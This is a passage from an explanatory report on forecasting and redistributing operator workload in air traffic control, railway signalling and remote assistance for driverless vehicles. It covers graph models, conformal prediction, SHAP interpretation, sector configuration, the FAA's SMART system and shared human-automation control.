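The number of aircraft alone does not predict a controller's workload well. In one of the London examples, the controller was in contact with four aircraft and gave them five instructions over the next ten minutes. In another, the controller was in contact with seven aircraft, with two more about to enter the sector, and gave 26 instructions. To find which aircraft added most to the workload, the researchers removed each one from the graph in turn and recorded how far the predicted total fell. The largest drops came mainly from removing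 aircraft that had just entered the sector or were climbing or descending through its centre.

Counting instructions can make a difficult ten minutes look easy, as the researchers acknowledge, because a good controller may resolve a difficult situation with a few well-chosen instructions. Predicting the details of each instruction is harder than predicting the count. Tan (2025), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for ATCO Command Lifecycle Modeling and Workload Prediction*, tried to predict how long each spoken command would last and the delay between the command and the aircraft's manoeuvre, but the best model explained only 19 per cent of the variation.

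Ten minutes is also short notice for opening another sector. Henderson, De Ath and Pepper (2026), in *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions*, extended the horizon to 45 minutes in the same London sector by forecasting pairs of aircraft that the controller would have to separate or watch closely. They divided the routes into short legs and used a year of traffic to calculate how often two aircraft on any two legs formed such a pair. The forecast adds up the possibilities:

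Expected pairs = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Oᵢ) × P(Oⱼ) × E[X | Oᵢ, Oⱼ]

P(Oᵢ) is the probability that an aircraft will be on leg i at the chosen time, and the last term is the historical rate at which encounters between the two legs needed attention. Suppose one aircraft has a 60 per cent chance of being on the first leg, another has a 50 per cent chance of being on the second, and 40 per cent of past encounters there needed attention. This pair adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.12, to the forecast. Probabilities matter because arrival times are uncertain. The model assumes a standard deviation of five minutes, which is enough for two aircraft expected to conflict to pass well clear of each other.

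On a test day in May 2025, the forecast's rank correlation with the actual number of pairs was 0.68, compared with 0.55 for a forecast of the number of aircraft. The improvement is statistically significant, but it comes from ten hours in one sector. The researchers determined the actual number of pairs with their own filter. The filter agreed well with controllers' judgements in 50 test situations, with an F1 of 0.84, but the researchers did not ask the controllers how hard they were working.

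### Forecasts with a statistical guarantee

In *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2023) predicted a set of possible workload ratings rather than a single rating, because a supervisor may treat a forecast of "5 out of 7" differently if the model could equally well have produced a 3. Six retired controllers handled simulated arrivals at Phoenix in three 25-minute runs: a moderate one, a busy one, and a busy one with turbulence, a radio failure, a change of runway and an aircraft short of fuel. They rated their workload from 1 to 7 three times in each run.

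The model again represents the aircraft as a graph, but this graph changes every five seconds as they move. Each prediction uses data from the last three minutes. The model gave the right rating 55 per cent of the time in the moderate runs, 74 per cent in the busy ones and 70 per cent in those with unusual events. A regression on the number of aircraft was right in less than a third of cases.

To turn single ratings into sets, Pang and colleagues used conformal prediction. The method needs a trained model that assigns a probability to each rating, and a batch of n further cases, known as the calibration set, for which the true rating is known. For each calibration case, one calculates a score:

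s = 1 − (the probability that the model gave to the true rating)

A high score means the model gave the true rating a low probability. When the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the cut-off, q̂, is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate chosen as acceptable. For a new case, the set contains every rating the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

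With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10 per cent, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every rating with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model then gives a new case probabilities of 0.08 for a rating of 3, 0.46 for 4, 0.28 for 5 and 0.18 for 6, the forecast is "4, 5 or 6".

The guarantee is that

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true rating) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

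which in this example means between 90 and 91 per cent. The reasoning is short. If the new case is the same kind of case as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the lowest 90, and in all those cases the set contains the true rating. Nothing in this argument requires a good model. A poor one has to produce larger sets to reach the same coverage, so the size of the set indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

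The argument does require the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. A model that someone calibrated on ordinary weekdays has no guarantee on the day of a storm. Workload data also come in sequence, and two snapshots five seconds apart are almost copies of each other, so a thousand of them contain much less information than a thousand separate situations. (The upper limit also assumes that no two scores are tied.)

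The assumption looks doubtful in the Phoenix experiment. Six controllers each gave three ratings in each of three runs, for at most 54 ratings, and the researchers filled in the values between them. They also used the same data to tune the model and to calibrate the sets, which the method's proof does not allow for. When they tested whether the calibration and test predictions came from the same distribution, the largest of the three p-values was about two in a trillion. Such a small p-value is strong evidence that the distributions differed, but the researchers took it as confirmation that they were the same.

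Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only to average coverage across all intervals. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 intervals are quiet and the sets are right in 95 per cent of them, but they are right in only 45 per cent of the 100 busy intervals. Overall coverage is still the promised 90 per cent, yet the sets are wrong more than half the time when the supervisor most needs them. Pang and colleagues looked for uneven coverage by grouping the sets by size, and found that it fell short in both kinds of busy run. Their check on the overall error rate instead found problems in the moderate runs. They had too little data for either result to be strong evidence.

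The sets were also large, typically containing about five of the seven possible ratings at an error rate of 5 per cent. A forecast that workload will be somewhere between 2 and 6 gives a supervisor very little information, although it accurately reflects the model's uncertainty.

### Too few examples of the worst days

Severe disruptions are rare, so even a large dataset contains few of them. The London instruction model is an example. When controllers gave 12 or more instructions in ten minutes, which happened in roughly a tenth of cases, XGBoost's median error was 3.6 instructions too few, and the graph network's was 2.0 too few. Henderson and colleagues credit the graph network's smaller error to their training method, which showed it the busiest situations far more often than they occurred. This method helps with situations that are uncommon in the data, but it can't supply examples of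 situations that never happened.

Gianazza's data contain no examples of high workload in the smallest French sectors, because a sector that cannot be divided further never appears in the records as split. The model may therefore miss overloads in these sectors, where opening another position is impossible. Gianazza suggests adding artificial examples, though someone would have to decide what counts as an overload in such a sector.

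The 45-minute London forecast has a similar gap. If the historical data never showed aircraft on two particular legs at the same time, Henderson and colleagues set the expected number of interactions for that pair to zero. This hardly matters on a normal day, but if a storm pushed traffic on to unusual routes, the forecast would count some of the least familiar encounters as no work. Infrabel's published 2023 results come from one February, and a single month may contain no major signalling failure on a given line.

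### When a forecast changes its own data

A forecast is useful only if someone acts on it, and acting on it changes the records used to train the next version of the model. None of these studies measured this effect.

Suppose that late freight trains combined with a closed track used to mean 700 seconds of work in 15 minutes. The model learns this pattern and gives a warning. The supervisor moves some of the trains to another workstation, and the logged workload is 450 seconds. In an accuracy test, the successful warning counts as an error of 250 seconds. If the developers then retrain the model on the new records without noting what the supervisor did, it learns to predict 450 seconds for the same conditions. It stops giving the warning, so the supervisor stops moving trains and the overload returns.

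The French labels would produce the opposite error. If a supervisor splits a sector because the model predicts high workload, the split will be labelled as high workload. The forecast will then appear correct even if one controller could have managed. After a few rounds of retraining, the model could look more accurate while mostly predicting how supervisors respond to its own forecasts.

Pang and colleagues note that controllers change their strategy when demand rises, which then affects their workload. An operator who can see a forecast might also start some work early or put off a call. To keep the data usable, a control room would have to record each forecast and what people did in response. It could also run a new model for a while without anyone acting on its forecasts, and compare them with what happened.

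### Why SHAP values do not show what automation does

The Belgian tool gives supervisors a reason for each forecast. For total workload, the most important input was how much the controller was using automation, with heavier use predicting lower workload. Sobrie and colleagues, drawing on research by Balfe and colleagues, suggest this is because controllers switch on automatic route setting when the situation is simple and workload is already low. If so, the forecasts do not show that a busy controller should use more automation.

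A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. In each of 1,000 intervals, automation adds 10 seconds of work because the controller has to check what the automation is about to do.

| Conditions | Automation | Intervals | Work in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | On | 540 | 210 seconds |
| Quiet | Off | 60 | 200 seconds |
| Disrupted | On | 60 | 510 seconds |
| Disrupted | Off | 340 | 500 seconds |

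The average over all intervals is 326 seconds. With automation on, it is 240 seconds, because nine in ten of those intervals are quiet, and with automation off, it is 455 seconds. A model whose only input is automation will predict these two averages, and its predictions will be useful. An input's SHAP value is its share of the difference between a prediction and the overall average. Automation is the only input here, so it gets the whole difference, and its SHAP value when on is 240 − 326, or −86 seconds.

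A supervisor who concludes from this that automation reduces work might tell every controller to leave it on. The model would predict an average of 240 seconds, but the true average would be 330, slightly more than before. Controllers in disrupted conditions would have 10 seconds of extra work when it is hardest to handle.

The natural remedy is to give the model the missing information. Suppose it also has an input for disruption and learns the table perfectly. It then predicts 210 seconds for a quiet interval with automation on. To divide the difference of −116 seconds between the two inputs, SHAP adds them in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. The result depends on what one assumes about an input that has not yet been added.

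One option is to infer the missing input from the known one, so that automation being on suggests a quiet interval. Adding automation first then changes the prediction from 326 to 240 seconds (−86), while adding it second changes it from 209 to 210 (+1). The average is −42.5 seconds, so automation still appears to save work. The other option is to draw the missing input from all 1,000 intervals, whether or not automation is on. Automation then contributes +4 seconds and the quiet conditions −120, so automation appears to add work even though the model, interval and prediction are the same.

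Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the second option is correct in principle, and that the creators of the SHAP software were wrong to treat it as an approximation of the first. The 2023 Belgian paper does not specify which option was used. Even the second option gives the right sign here only because the model has the one input that matters and has learned its effect correctly. The real model includes delays and the number of trains, which should account for part of the difference between quiet and disrupted intervals. It has no input for a driver who sounds unsure over the telephone, or for the controller's sense that trouble is coming, and either could be why the controller turned the automation off.

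In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's creators, also caution against using SHAP to decide what to change in the world. They do consider it useful for explaining what a model is doing and for finding faults in it. Of the two Infrabel papers, the 2023 version refers to the "impact" of a partner's workload, while Sobrie and colleagues in 2024 refer only to "associations". "Associations" is the safer word because two controllers who share a zone also share its late trains, and both may be busy for that reason alone.

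Automation may well reduce workload, as it did in simulator experiments by Balfe and colleagues and by Brandenburger and colleagues. Those results are better evidence of its effect than any SHAP value because the researchers controlled when the automation was on. A control room could get similar evidence from live traffic by varying the automation's default setting between comparable shifts, within limits its safety staff accept, and comparing the workload.

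## Redistributing work among operators, sectors and flights

An organisation that expects an operator to have too much work can give some of it to someone else, change the area each person controls, or move the traffic. The choice depends largely on how much warning there is. A railway supervisor can rearrange desks within 15 minutes, but a flow manager who wants to hold an aircraft on the ground has to decide before it takes off.

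### Moving work between desks

In an invented example, the Belgian supervisor's dashboard marks a traffic controller as overloaded, with 620 seconds of work expected in the next 15 minutes. The work includes 180 seconds moving trains, 140 adapting routes, 40 changing the automation, 170 on the telephone and 90 recording the reasons for delays. The forecast for a controller at a neighbouring desk is 180 seconds.

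When redistributing work, the supervisor can start with tasks that can wait. A controller must set signals for trains immediately but can record the reasons for delays an hour later. People under pressure may prioritise their own tasks poorly. Sobrie and colleagues cite research in which a heavy workload led people to favour easier tasks, which hurt their performance.

If 530 seconds is still too much, the supervisor can move some trains to the neighbouring controller. Suppose those trains account for 200 seconds of work, and the handover takes each controller a minute.

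| | Busy desk | Quiet desk | Both desks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 620 s | 180 s | 800 s |
| After postponing the delay records | 530 s | 180 s | 710 s |
| After also moving some trains | 390 s | 440 s | 830 s |

Moving the trains adds two minutes to the combined workload, but neither controller now has more than 440 seconds of work. The move is worthwhile if the busy spell will last an hour. If it will end in 15 minutes, the supervisor may do better to leave the trains where they are, because returning them would require another handover.

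The screens show the forecast only for the present division of work, so the supervisor has to estimate how a change would affect each desk. The operator at a neighbouring desk, for example, may be slower with unfamiliar trains. The dashboard's SHAP values can point to something worth checking, such as late trains, but they do not show what effect a change would have.

The dashboard can also help with underload, for example by showing two quiet desks that one person could run at night. Sobrie and colleagues tested how well the system predicts workload but did not compare control rooms with and without it, so it is unknown whether supervisors who use the dashboard prevent more overloads.

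### Splitting and merging sectors

Air traffic control units usually share out work by changing the sectors. British group supervisors decide the sector configuration and the roster using tools that estimate traffic hours ahead. According to Henderson and colleagues, these tools rely on rough measures, such as the number of aircraft in a sector or the number climbing and descending, and assume that each flight will follow its filed route. They can overestimate the difficulty of a quiet sector because a few aircraft are on routes that are usually troublesome. A supervisor who believed such a forecast would open a sector unnecessarily and assign a controller to it who might be needed later.

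The London forecast of aircraft pairs is meant to improve these decisions. Its 45-minute horizon gives supervisors enough time to bring a controller back from a break and open a sector, but not to change who comes to work that day. Like the Belgian researchers, Henderson and colleagues tested the forecast but not the decisions supervisors made with it.

A computer can also propose the configuration. Sobrie and colleagues cite a 2010 paper in which Gianazza combined a neural network that predicts workload with a tree search for the best way to divide the airspace. *Automatic Airspace Sectorisation* (2013), a survey of such methods, describes a similar system, whose neural network learns from past traffic and sector configurations. The system then searches for a configuration with few sectors and acceptable workloads, using branch and bound, which discards groups of options without examining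 each one.

In an invented example, four elementary sectors, A, B, C and D, lie in a row, and a controller can work any group of adjacent sectors as one. The model forecasts each possible group's workload as a percentage of what one controller can handle, and the control room sets a limit of 85%.

| Group | A | B | C | D | AB | BC | CD | ABC | BCD | ABCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
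| Forecast | 35 | 50 | 45 | 25 | 80 | 110 | 65 | 150 | 130 | 170 |

The row can be divided in eight ways. The search begins with the group that will contain A. ABC and ABCD are both over the limit, so it drops every configuration that includes either of them. It then tries AB, which leaves C and D. Together these come to 65, which is within the limit, so the search has found a solution with two controllers.

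Next the search tries A alone. To equal the two-controller solution, B, C and D would have to form a single sector, but BCD is over the limit. Every other configuration with A alone needs at least three controllers, so the search can discard them all and stop.

Eight configurations are few enough to check by hand, but twenty sectors in a row would have 524,288. Real sectors also lie above and below one another and border several others, which allows many more combinations. Unless a computer could discard most of them, it might not finish checking before the traffic had changed.

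The result depends heavily on the forecasts. If AB needs 90 per cent of a controller's capacity rather than the forecast 80, the chosen configuration overloads a controller. A program that compares thousands of configurations and picks the one with the lowest forecasts will tend to choose one whose workload the model has underestimated. A lower workload limit would leave some margin for this error but require more controllers.

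A search that considers each moment separately may also open and close the same sector every few minutes. Each change requires controllers to brief one another and transfer aircraft. A method by Bloem and Gupta, also in the survey, therefore penalizes these changes as well as workload, and it accounts for uncertainty in the aircraft's predicted paths. It measures workload as the largest number of aircraft in the sector during the period, divided by that sector's upper limit. Bloem and Gupta tested the method on historical traffic in high-altitude sectors around Cleveland.

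Splitting sectors eventually stops helping. Each new boundary requires more coordination between controllers, the smallest sectors cannot be divided, and each sector needs a controller qualified to work it. When splitting no longer helps, the remaining option is to change the traffic.

### How SMART works

The FAA's new planning system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), looks for congestion and proposes changes to traffic, mostly before aircraft depart. It is an addition to Flow Management Data and Services, which will provide the data that the FAA's national command center uses to balance traffic against capacity. On 22 June 2026, the FAA announced a contract with the software company Air Space Intelligence for both systems in *MODERN SKIES* (2026). *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the contract is worth $875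 million over 12 years.

SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. Because a sector's capacity depends on who is available to work it, planners could in principle use this information to send fewer flights through an area that will be short of controllers that afternoon.

The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 for flights at Reagan National, Washington Dulles and Baltimore/Washington International airports. On 10 November it announced an extension to the airspace of all 22 en route centers in the country.

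In *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, Ryan and Pope (2026) report that FAA specialists in Washington review the system's data and send scheduling recommendations to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center passes them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them.

Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said earlier at a media event that "a controller will get a notice" up to two hours before a conflict and could then adjust a flight's path, according to AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies*. The November accounts differ, and they are the better guide to how SMART works now because they are more recent and more specific. A controller who gets a notice has one more thing to read and judge while separating aircraft, whereas a recommendation sent to a manager uses the manager's time.

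Suppose too many flights are due to cross one sector at five o'clock. Without earlier action, the sector's controller would have to manage them in the air by turning some, slowing others and changing altitudes. With SMART, traffic managers might delay two departures or reroute them. This shifts the decision about which flights give way from the controller to the traffic managers, who make it hours earlier, when they have more options but a less certain forecast.

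Some of this authority comes from the airlines. Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, told a Senate hearing that the agency should manage the traffic itself and not leave airlines to schedule flights however they want, according to NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, is more conciliatory and describes the shared forecasts as helping the FAA and the airlines agree on routes and departure times.

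Controllers remain responsible for separation. They still talk to pilots, resolve conflicts that planning missed, and handle emergencies and unexpected weather. On the levels of automation, SMART is decision support because several people can stop a recommendation before it affects a flight. It is less clear what a controller can do after a manager has accepted a recommendation. More than two dozen members of Congress asked about this in a letter of 9 October published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). They also asked whether the FAA records which recommendations people accept or override.

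### Whether SMART reduces controllers' workload

The government has repeatedly said that SMART will make controllers' work easier. Duffy promised at the launch that it would "reduce stress on air traffic controllers", and Bedford had spoken in June of "easing controller workload". This is plausible, because controllers would have fewer conflicts to resolve if SMART prevented some from arising.

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, told NPR that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not comment on its effect on the workforce. The FAA therefore introduced the system without help from the organisation best placed to collect controllers' views.

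Dave Riley, a retired controller with more than 20 years at the FAA, told NPR that SMART would be "another tool in the toolbox". Riley was not worried about the software taking control, because people would still separate the aircraft. But Riley doubted that the software would do much about the controller shortage. Better planning can smooth the peaks at an understaffed facility, but someone still has to work the positions.

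The members of Congress were more worried. They wrote that, according to several sources, frontline safety staff had learned of the launch only days in advance or not at all. They feared that a new tool could add to the burden on already overworked staff, and that tired staff might rely too much on its recommendations. They asked the FAA to pause SMART until it had explained its testing, training and plan for evaluating the system.

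On the day of the launch, Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia, called for the system to be suspended (*Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA*, 2026). By 2 October, a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries, Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. The main airline trade association has supported the project throughout.

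The letter's signatories understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before extending it. Ninety days from the launch would have been 20 December, but the FAA announced the national extension after 50 days. Its announcement did not answer the questions about testing and training.

The FAA reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is between three and four flights a day, and 30 hours of flying time in total. These figures describe benefits to airlines and passengers but include no measure of controllers' workload, such as ratings, the number of instructions or the time spent on coordination, so they neither support nor contradict the claim about stress.

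Fuel savings are a poor measure of how rerouting affects controllers' workload. A shorter route may take an aircraft through a busier sector, while a longer one may avoid conflicts. Rerouting also transfers the aircraft to a different controller. Suppose one sector has 12 aircraft and its neighbour has 8. A rough guide to the difficulty of each is the number of pairs that could come into conflict, which for n aircraft is n(n − 1)/2. If traffic managers move two aircraft from the busy sector to the quiet one, the number of pairs falls from 66 to 45 in the first and rises from 28 to 45 in the second.

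| | Busy sector | Quiet sector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs before | 66 | 28 | 94 |
| Pairs after | 45 | 45 | 90 |

The first controller has about a third fewer pairs to watch and the second has 61 per cent more, but the total hardly changes. This may still be very worthwhile, because overload in one sector is more dangerous than moderate work in two. However, a study of only the first controller would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

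A fair test would measure the workload of traffic managers and of every affected sector, including those that receive the diverted flights. The FAA expects traffic managers to benefit from having data in one place, because staff now often use many screens and spreadsheets, but they will also have recommendations to review. The staged launch offered a chance to compare centers with SMART against similar centers without it. The national extension makes that comparison harder, unless the FAA collected suitable data beforehand or some centers start using the system later than others.

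### Fewer conflicts, more hours

SMART may not reduce controllers' workload, even if it makes each hour easier at first. The FAA wants more capacity as well as fewer delays, and its fact sheet lists room for new airlines, cargo operators and small electric aircraft among the benefits. If additional flights use the capacity that better planning creates, controllers could be as busy as before while handling more traffic.

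The FAA also wants controllers to spend more than five hours of each eight-hour shift controlling traffic (time on position). *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* reports that they averaged 4.01 hours in fiscal year 2025, down from 4.68 in 2008. They spent 1.20 hours on other duties and were available for 2.30 hours, excluding an hour for lunch and breaks. The FAA calculates that meeting this goal would be enough to reach its current staffing targets, because the same people would provide about a quarter more hours of control.

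Most of the increase in controllers' time on position would come from better scheduling, which local managers now do by hand. The FAA also expects its modernised systems to "support increases in time on position" by cutting administrative work. In the same plan, it promises that a redesigned airspace will reduce controllers' workload, stress and fatigue.

A controller's workload can fall per hour but rise per shift. If the work in each hour falls by 10 per cent and time on position rises from four hours to five, a controller does 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 hours' worth of work at the old intensity, or 12.5 per cent more per shift. The new tools would have to reduce the work in each hour by 20 per cent to leave the total unchanged. The FAA has published nothing about SMART that indicates whether a reduction of that size is realistic.

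The case for longer hours at the desk is reasonable. Overtime reached 7.3 per cent in 2025 and cost $259 million, and much of it is mandatory. The FAA argues that chronic overtime causes fatigue and burnout and drives people to leave. An extra hour at the desk during a normal shift may be less tiring than a sixth day of work. Some of the 2.30 available hours may also result from scheduling too many controllers when traffic is light.

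However, available time may let a supervisor open another sector when a storm arrives, or relieve someone after a difficult session. If schedulers remove most of it, the control room will look more efficient on ordinary days but have less spare capacity when conditions are bad. The effect on fatigue would also depend on how they arrange the extra hour, since several short sessions with breaks are different from one long one.

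### How many vehicles one person can assist

Remote assistance for driverless vehicles makes the trade between free time and extra work explicit, because an operating company decides how many vehicles each person looks after. Researchers who study people working with robots call the largest possible number the fan-out:

FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can be left alone before it needs help, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator takes to help it. While one vehicle is driving by itself, the operator has time to help NT / IT others, so one operator can handle NT / IT + 1 vehicles in total.

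If a vehicle can drive for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, the fan-out is 18/2 + 1, or ten vehicles. Each vehicle goes through a 20-minute cycle, and ten of them need 20 minutes of help in that time. The operator is never idle. For any number of vehicles N, the share of time the operator is busy is

Busy share = N × IT / (NT + IT)

If the company wants operators to be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, N can be at most 0.7 × 20 / 2, which is seven.

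Both calculations assume that requests never overlap. In practice, two vehicles may need help at once, and then one has to wait. A standard queueing model roughly estimates the effect. It assumes that requests arrive at random, that handling times vary widely around the 2-minute average, and that one operator answers requests in the order they arrive. The times between requests and the handling times both follow exponential distributions.

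| Vehicles | Busy share, evenly spaced requests | Busy share, random requests | Average wait, random requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 64% | 1.9 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | 83% | 4.0 minutes |

The busy share is lower with random requests because a vehicle that is already waiting cannot send another request. With ten vehicles, the operator appears to have some spare time, but the average vehicle waits twice as long as the help itself takes. With seven, the average wait is still nearly two minutes. Such waits may annoy passengers, and a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane may block other people.

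Requests are also likely to come in clusters, which the model doesn't include. A flooded street or a failed set of traffic lights can stop several vehicles at once. If all seven needed help at the same time and each took two minutes, the last would wait 12 minutes. Companies can reduce these waits by having a group of operators share all the vehicles, so that anyone who is free can take the next request.

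The ratio of vehicles to operators is a poor measure of workload by itself. Someone responsible for 40 vehicles that each need help 1 per cent of the time is busy for 40 per cent of a shift, while someone with ten vehicles that each need help 8 per cent of the time is busy for 80 per cent. The ratio also depends on whether a company counts all its vehicles or only those on the road, and all its remote staff or only those on duty. A company with three shifts could report a ratio three times as high for the same work by counting only the staff on duty.

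Experiments can measure the interaction time. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a prototype workstation at the German Aerospace Center. The workstation had six screens and a touchscreen, and showed video from the vehicle's cameras, a map and a list of requests. The analysis covered 34 people aged 23 to 31 with the engineering or technical qualifications that German law requires for the job. They gave the vehicle permission, or a route or waypoints to follow, but never steered it.

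Each participant dealt with three situations, one vehicle at a time. In some runs they also did a memory task, which stood in for the other demands of the job. They heard a digit every five seconds and had to say whether it matched the previous digit (the easier version) or the one before that (the harder version). The table gives the average time from accepting a request to completing it.

| Situation | What the operator did | No memory task | Easier task | Harder task |
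|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle that the vehicle could not interpret | Gave clearance to continue | 33 s | 29 s | 34 s |
| Parked vehicle blocking the lane | Set waypoints around it | 51 s | 47 s | 54 s |
| Closed road | Chose another route | 46 s | 45 s | 54 s |

Participants took another 6 to 8 seconds on average to accept the request. They were significantly slower, by about 7 seconds, with the harder memory task than with the easier one, but their times with either task did not differ significantly from their times without one. Participants always did the runs without the memory task first, so practice may have hidden some of the effect of the extra work.

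With acceptance included, the slowest combination took about a minute. If a vehicle needed a minute of help after every 18 minutes of driving, the fan-out would be 19, and a 70 per cent ceiling would allow 13 vehicles. But the 18 minutes is an invented figure, and the real interval would depend on the vehicle's software and the roads it uses. The minute is probably too short as well, because all three situations were routine, participants had practised them, and nobody had to switch between vehicles. Remembering digits takes effort, but unlike switching vehicles, it does not require an operator to make sense of a new street scene.

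Better driving software changes both times in the formula. If it doubles the neglect time from 18 minutes to 36, an operator who keeps seven vehicles is busy for 37 per cent of the time instead of 70, and may become underloaded. A company that applies the 70 per cent ceiling can instead assign 13 vehicles, leaving the operator about as busy as before. But if the software improves by handling the easy cases itself, the remaining requests will be harder. If they take four minutes each instead of two, the limit returns to seven vehicles.

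## Dividing tasks between the operator and the machine

Remote assistance divides work by case: the vehicle's software drives and passes to the operator only the situations it cannot resolve. A control room can also divide work this way, but most existing tools divide it by function, with the machine doing one stage of every task and the operator doing the next. Designers can fix the division in advance or let it change during a shift. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) calls a changing division adaptable if the operator makes the changes, adaptive if the system makes them, and hybrid if either can.

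| Division | What triggers a handover | Who holds authority | New coordination work |
|---|---|---|---|
| By function | The machine finishes its stage, for example by raising an alert | The operator, who accepts or rejects the result | Checking the machine's output |
| By case | A flight, train or vehicle arrives, or its situation changes | Operator and machine each control their own cases | Resolving conflicts between the two sets of cases |
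| By operator choice (adaptable) | The operator delegates a task or takes it back | The operator | Choosing what to delegate and keeping track of it |
| By automatic switching (adaptive) | Workload, traffic or another measure crosses a threshold | The system, unless the operator can approve or veto the change | Noticing the change and knowing who now has each task |

Operator choice and automatic switching can apply to functions or to whole cases, so a real system may combine several rows of the table.

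### By function or by flight

When software detects a conflict between two aircraft and proposes a solution, the controller has to judge the proposal. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, argue that this can take longer than solving the problem unaided, because the controller repeats much of the analysis. They compare checking the software's proposals to sitting beside a trainee and monitoring everything the trainee does. As engineers automate more functions, the controller spends more time monitoring and has to step in mainly when the machine cannot handle a critical situation.

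Another way to divide the work is to give the machine every function for some flights and leave the other flights entirely to the controller. Controllers who still handle whole flights keep practising every part of the job. The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, is developing such a system. Under its plan, a computer would handle simple, routine flights and controllers would keep the complex ones (de Rooij, 2025). De Rooij's Delft University of Technology thesis, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, is based on experiments with Maastricht controllers.

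Railways are exploring other divisions for rescheduling trains after a disruption. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two. In one, software detects the problem, chooses a remedy and carries it out, while supervisors adjust settings such as which trains have priority. In the other, people and software both propose solutions and check each other's. Dividing the trains between people and software would probably be harder than dividing flights, because trains that share a track can rarely overtake, and a decision about one often determines what the next can do.

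### Six controllers choose their own flights

In *Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2021), De Rooij, Borst and colleagues had six professional Maastricht controllers share a simulated airspace with software. A 2024 article describes the same experiment in more detail, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

Each controller worked the same 90 minutes of traffic, with about 21 aircraft in the airspace at a time. The software kept its own flights apart by changing their altitude, climbing them as early as possible and descending them as late as possible. It could not turn an aircraft or send it on a shortcut, and it did not show its next planned action.

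An approaching flight appeared in green if the system suggested that the controller take it and in blue if it suggested the machine. The rule behind the suggestions was different for each of the six controllers. For two of them it depended on how far the flight had to climb or descend, and for two others on which of two sectors the flight entered first. The system suggested that the fifth controller keep every flight and that the sixth delegate every flight. The controllers didn't know which rule applied to them, and they could switch a flight between themselves and the machine at any time.

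Most of the controllers largely ignored the suggestions about which flights to delegate to the machine. One was advised to keep every flight but still delegated at least half of them. Only one controller tried to follow the suggested allocation, after noticing that the machine was handling an entire sector. This controller found it difficult to handle a single manual flight among automated ones.

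The controllers ignored the suggestions but still used the machine, keeping flights under their own control for only 23 per cent of the total flight time. Before the experiment, they all reported high trust in automation in general. They had very little trust in this software after ten minutes of training, but much more by the end of the session, mainly because they had seen it perform well. The simulation made its task easier, with no wind, emergencies or delayed responses from pilots. The suggestions took no account of which flights were likely to come into conflict, so the controllers had good reason to ignore them.

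In many handovers, the controller accepted a flight, sent it directly to its exit point, made sure that nothing was in the way and then delegated it to the software. Of the flights that were handed over, 43 per cent spent less than a minute with the controller. Some controllers took flights back shortly before a descent because they could not tell when the software would begin it.

The controllers issued 51 per cent of all instructions, although they controlled the flights for less than a quarter of the time. This may be why their workload ratings did not correlate significantly with the share of flights they delegated. They mostly delegated flights that needed little further work, so counting delegated flights would exaggerate how much the software helped.

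### Conflicts between a controller's flight and the machine's

The controllers paid less attention to the blue flights, even though they knew they were still responsible for them. One controller was surprised by an alert that two aircraft would soon be too close. The controller had missed the automated aircraft because it was coming out of "a sea of blue aircraft".

When air traffic is divided by flight, a human may control one aircraft in a conflict while a machine controls the other. De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, identify these mixed conflicts as a new problem that comes with dividing traffic this way.

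Suppose a controller is handling a westbound flight at 34,000 feet, and the machine is handling a flight bound for Amsterdam at 38,000 feet that must descend through that altitude. The best solution may be to start the descent early, so that the Amsterdam flight is well below the other before their paths cross. A controller in charge of both aircraft could give that instruction, but one in charge of only the westbound flight has to guess when the machine will begin the descent, or turn the westbound flight to be safe.

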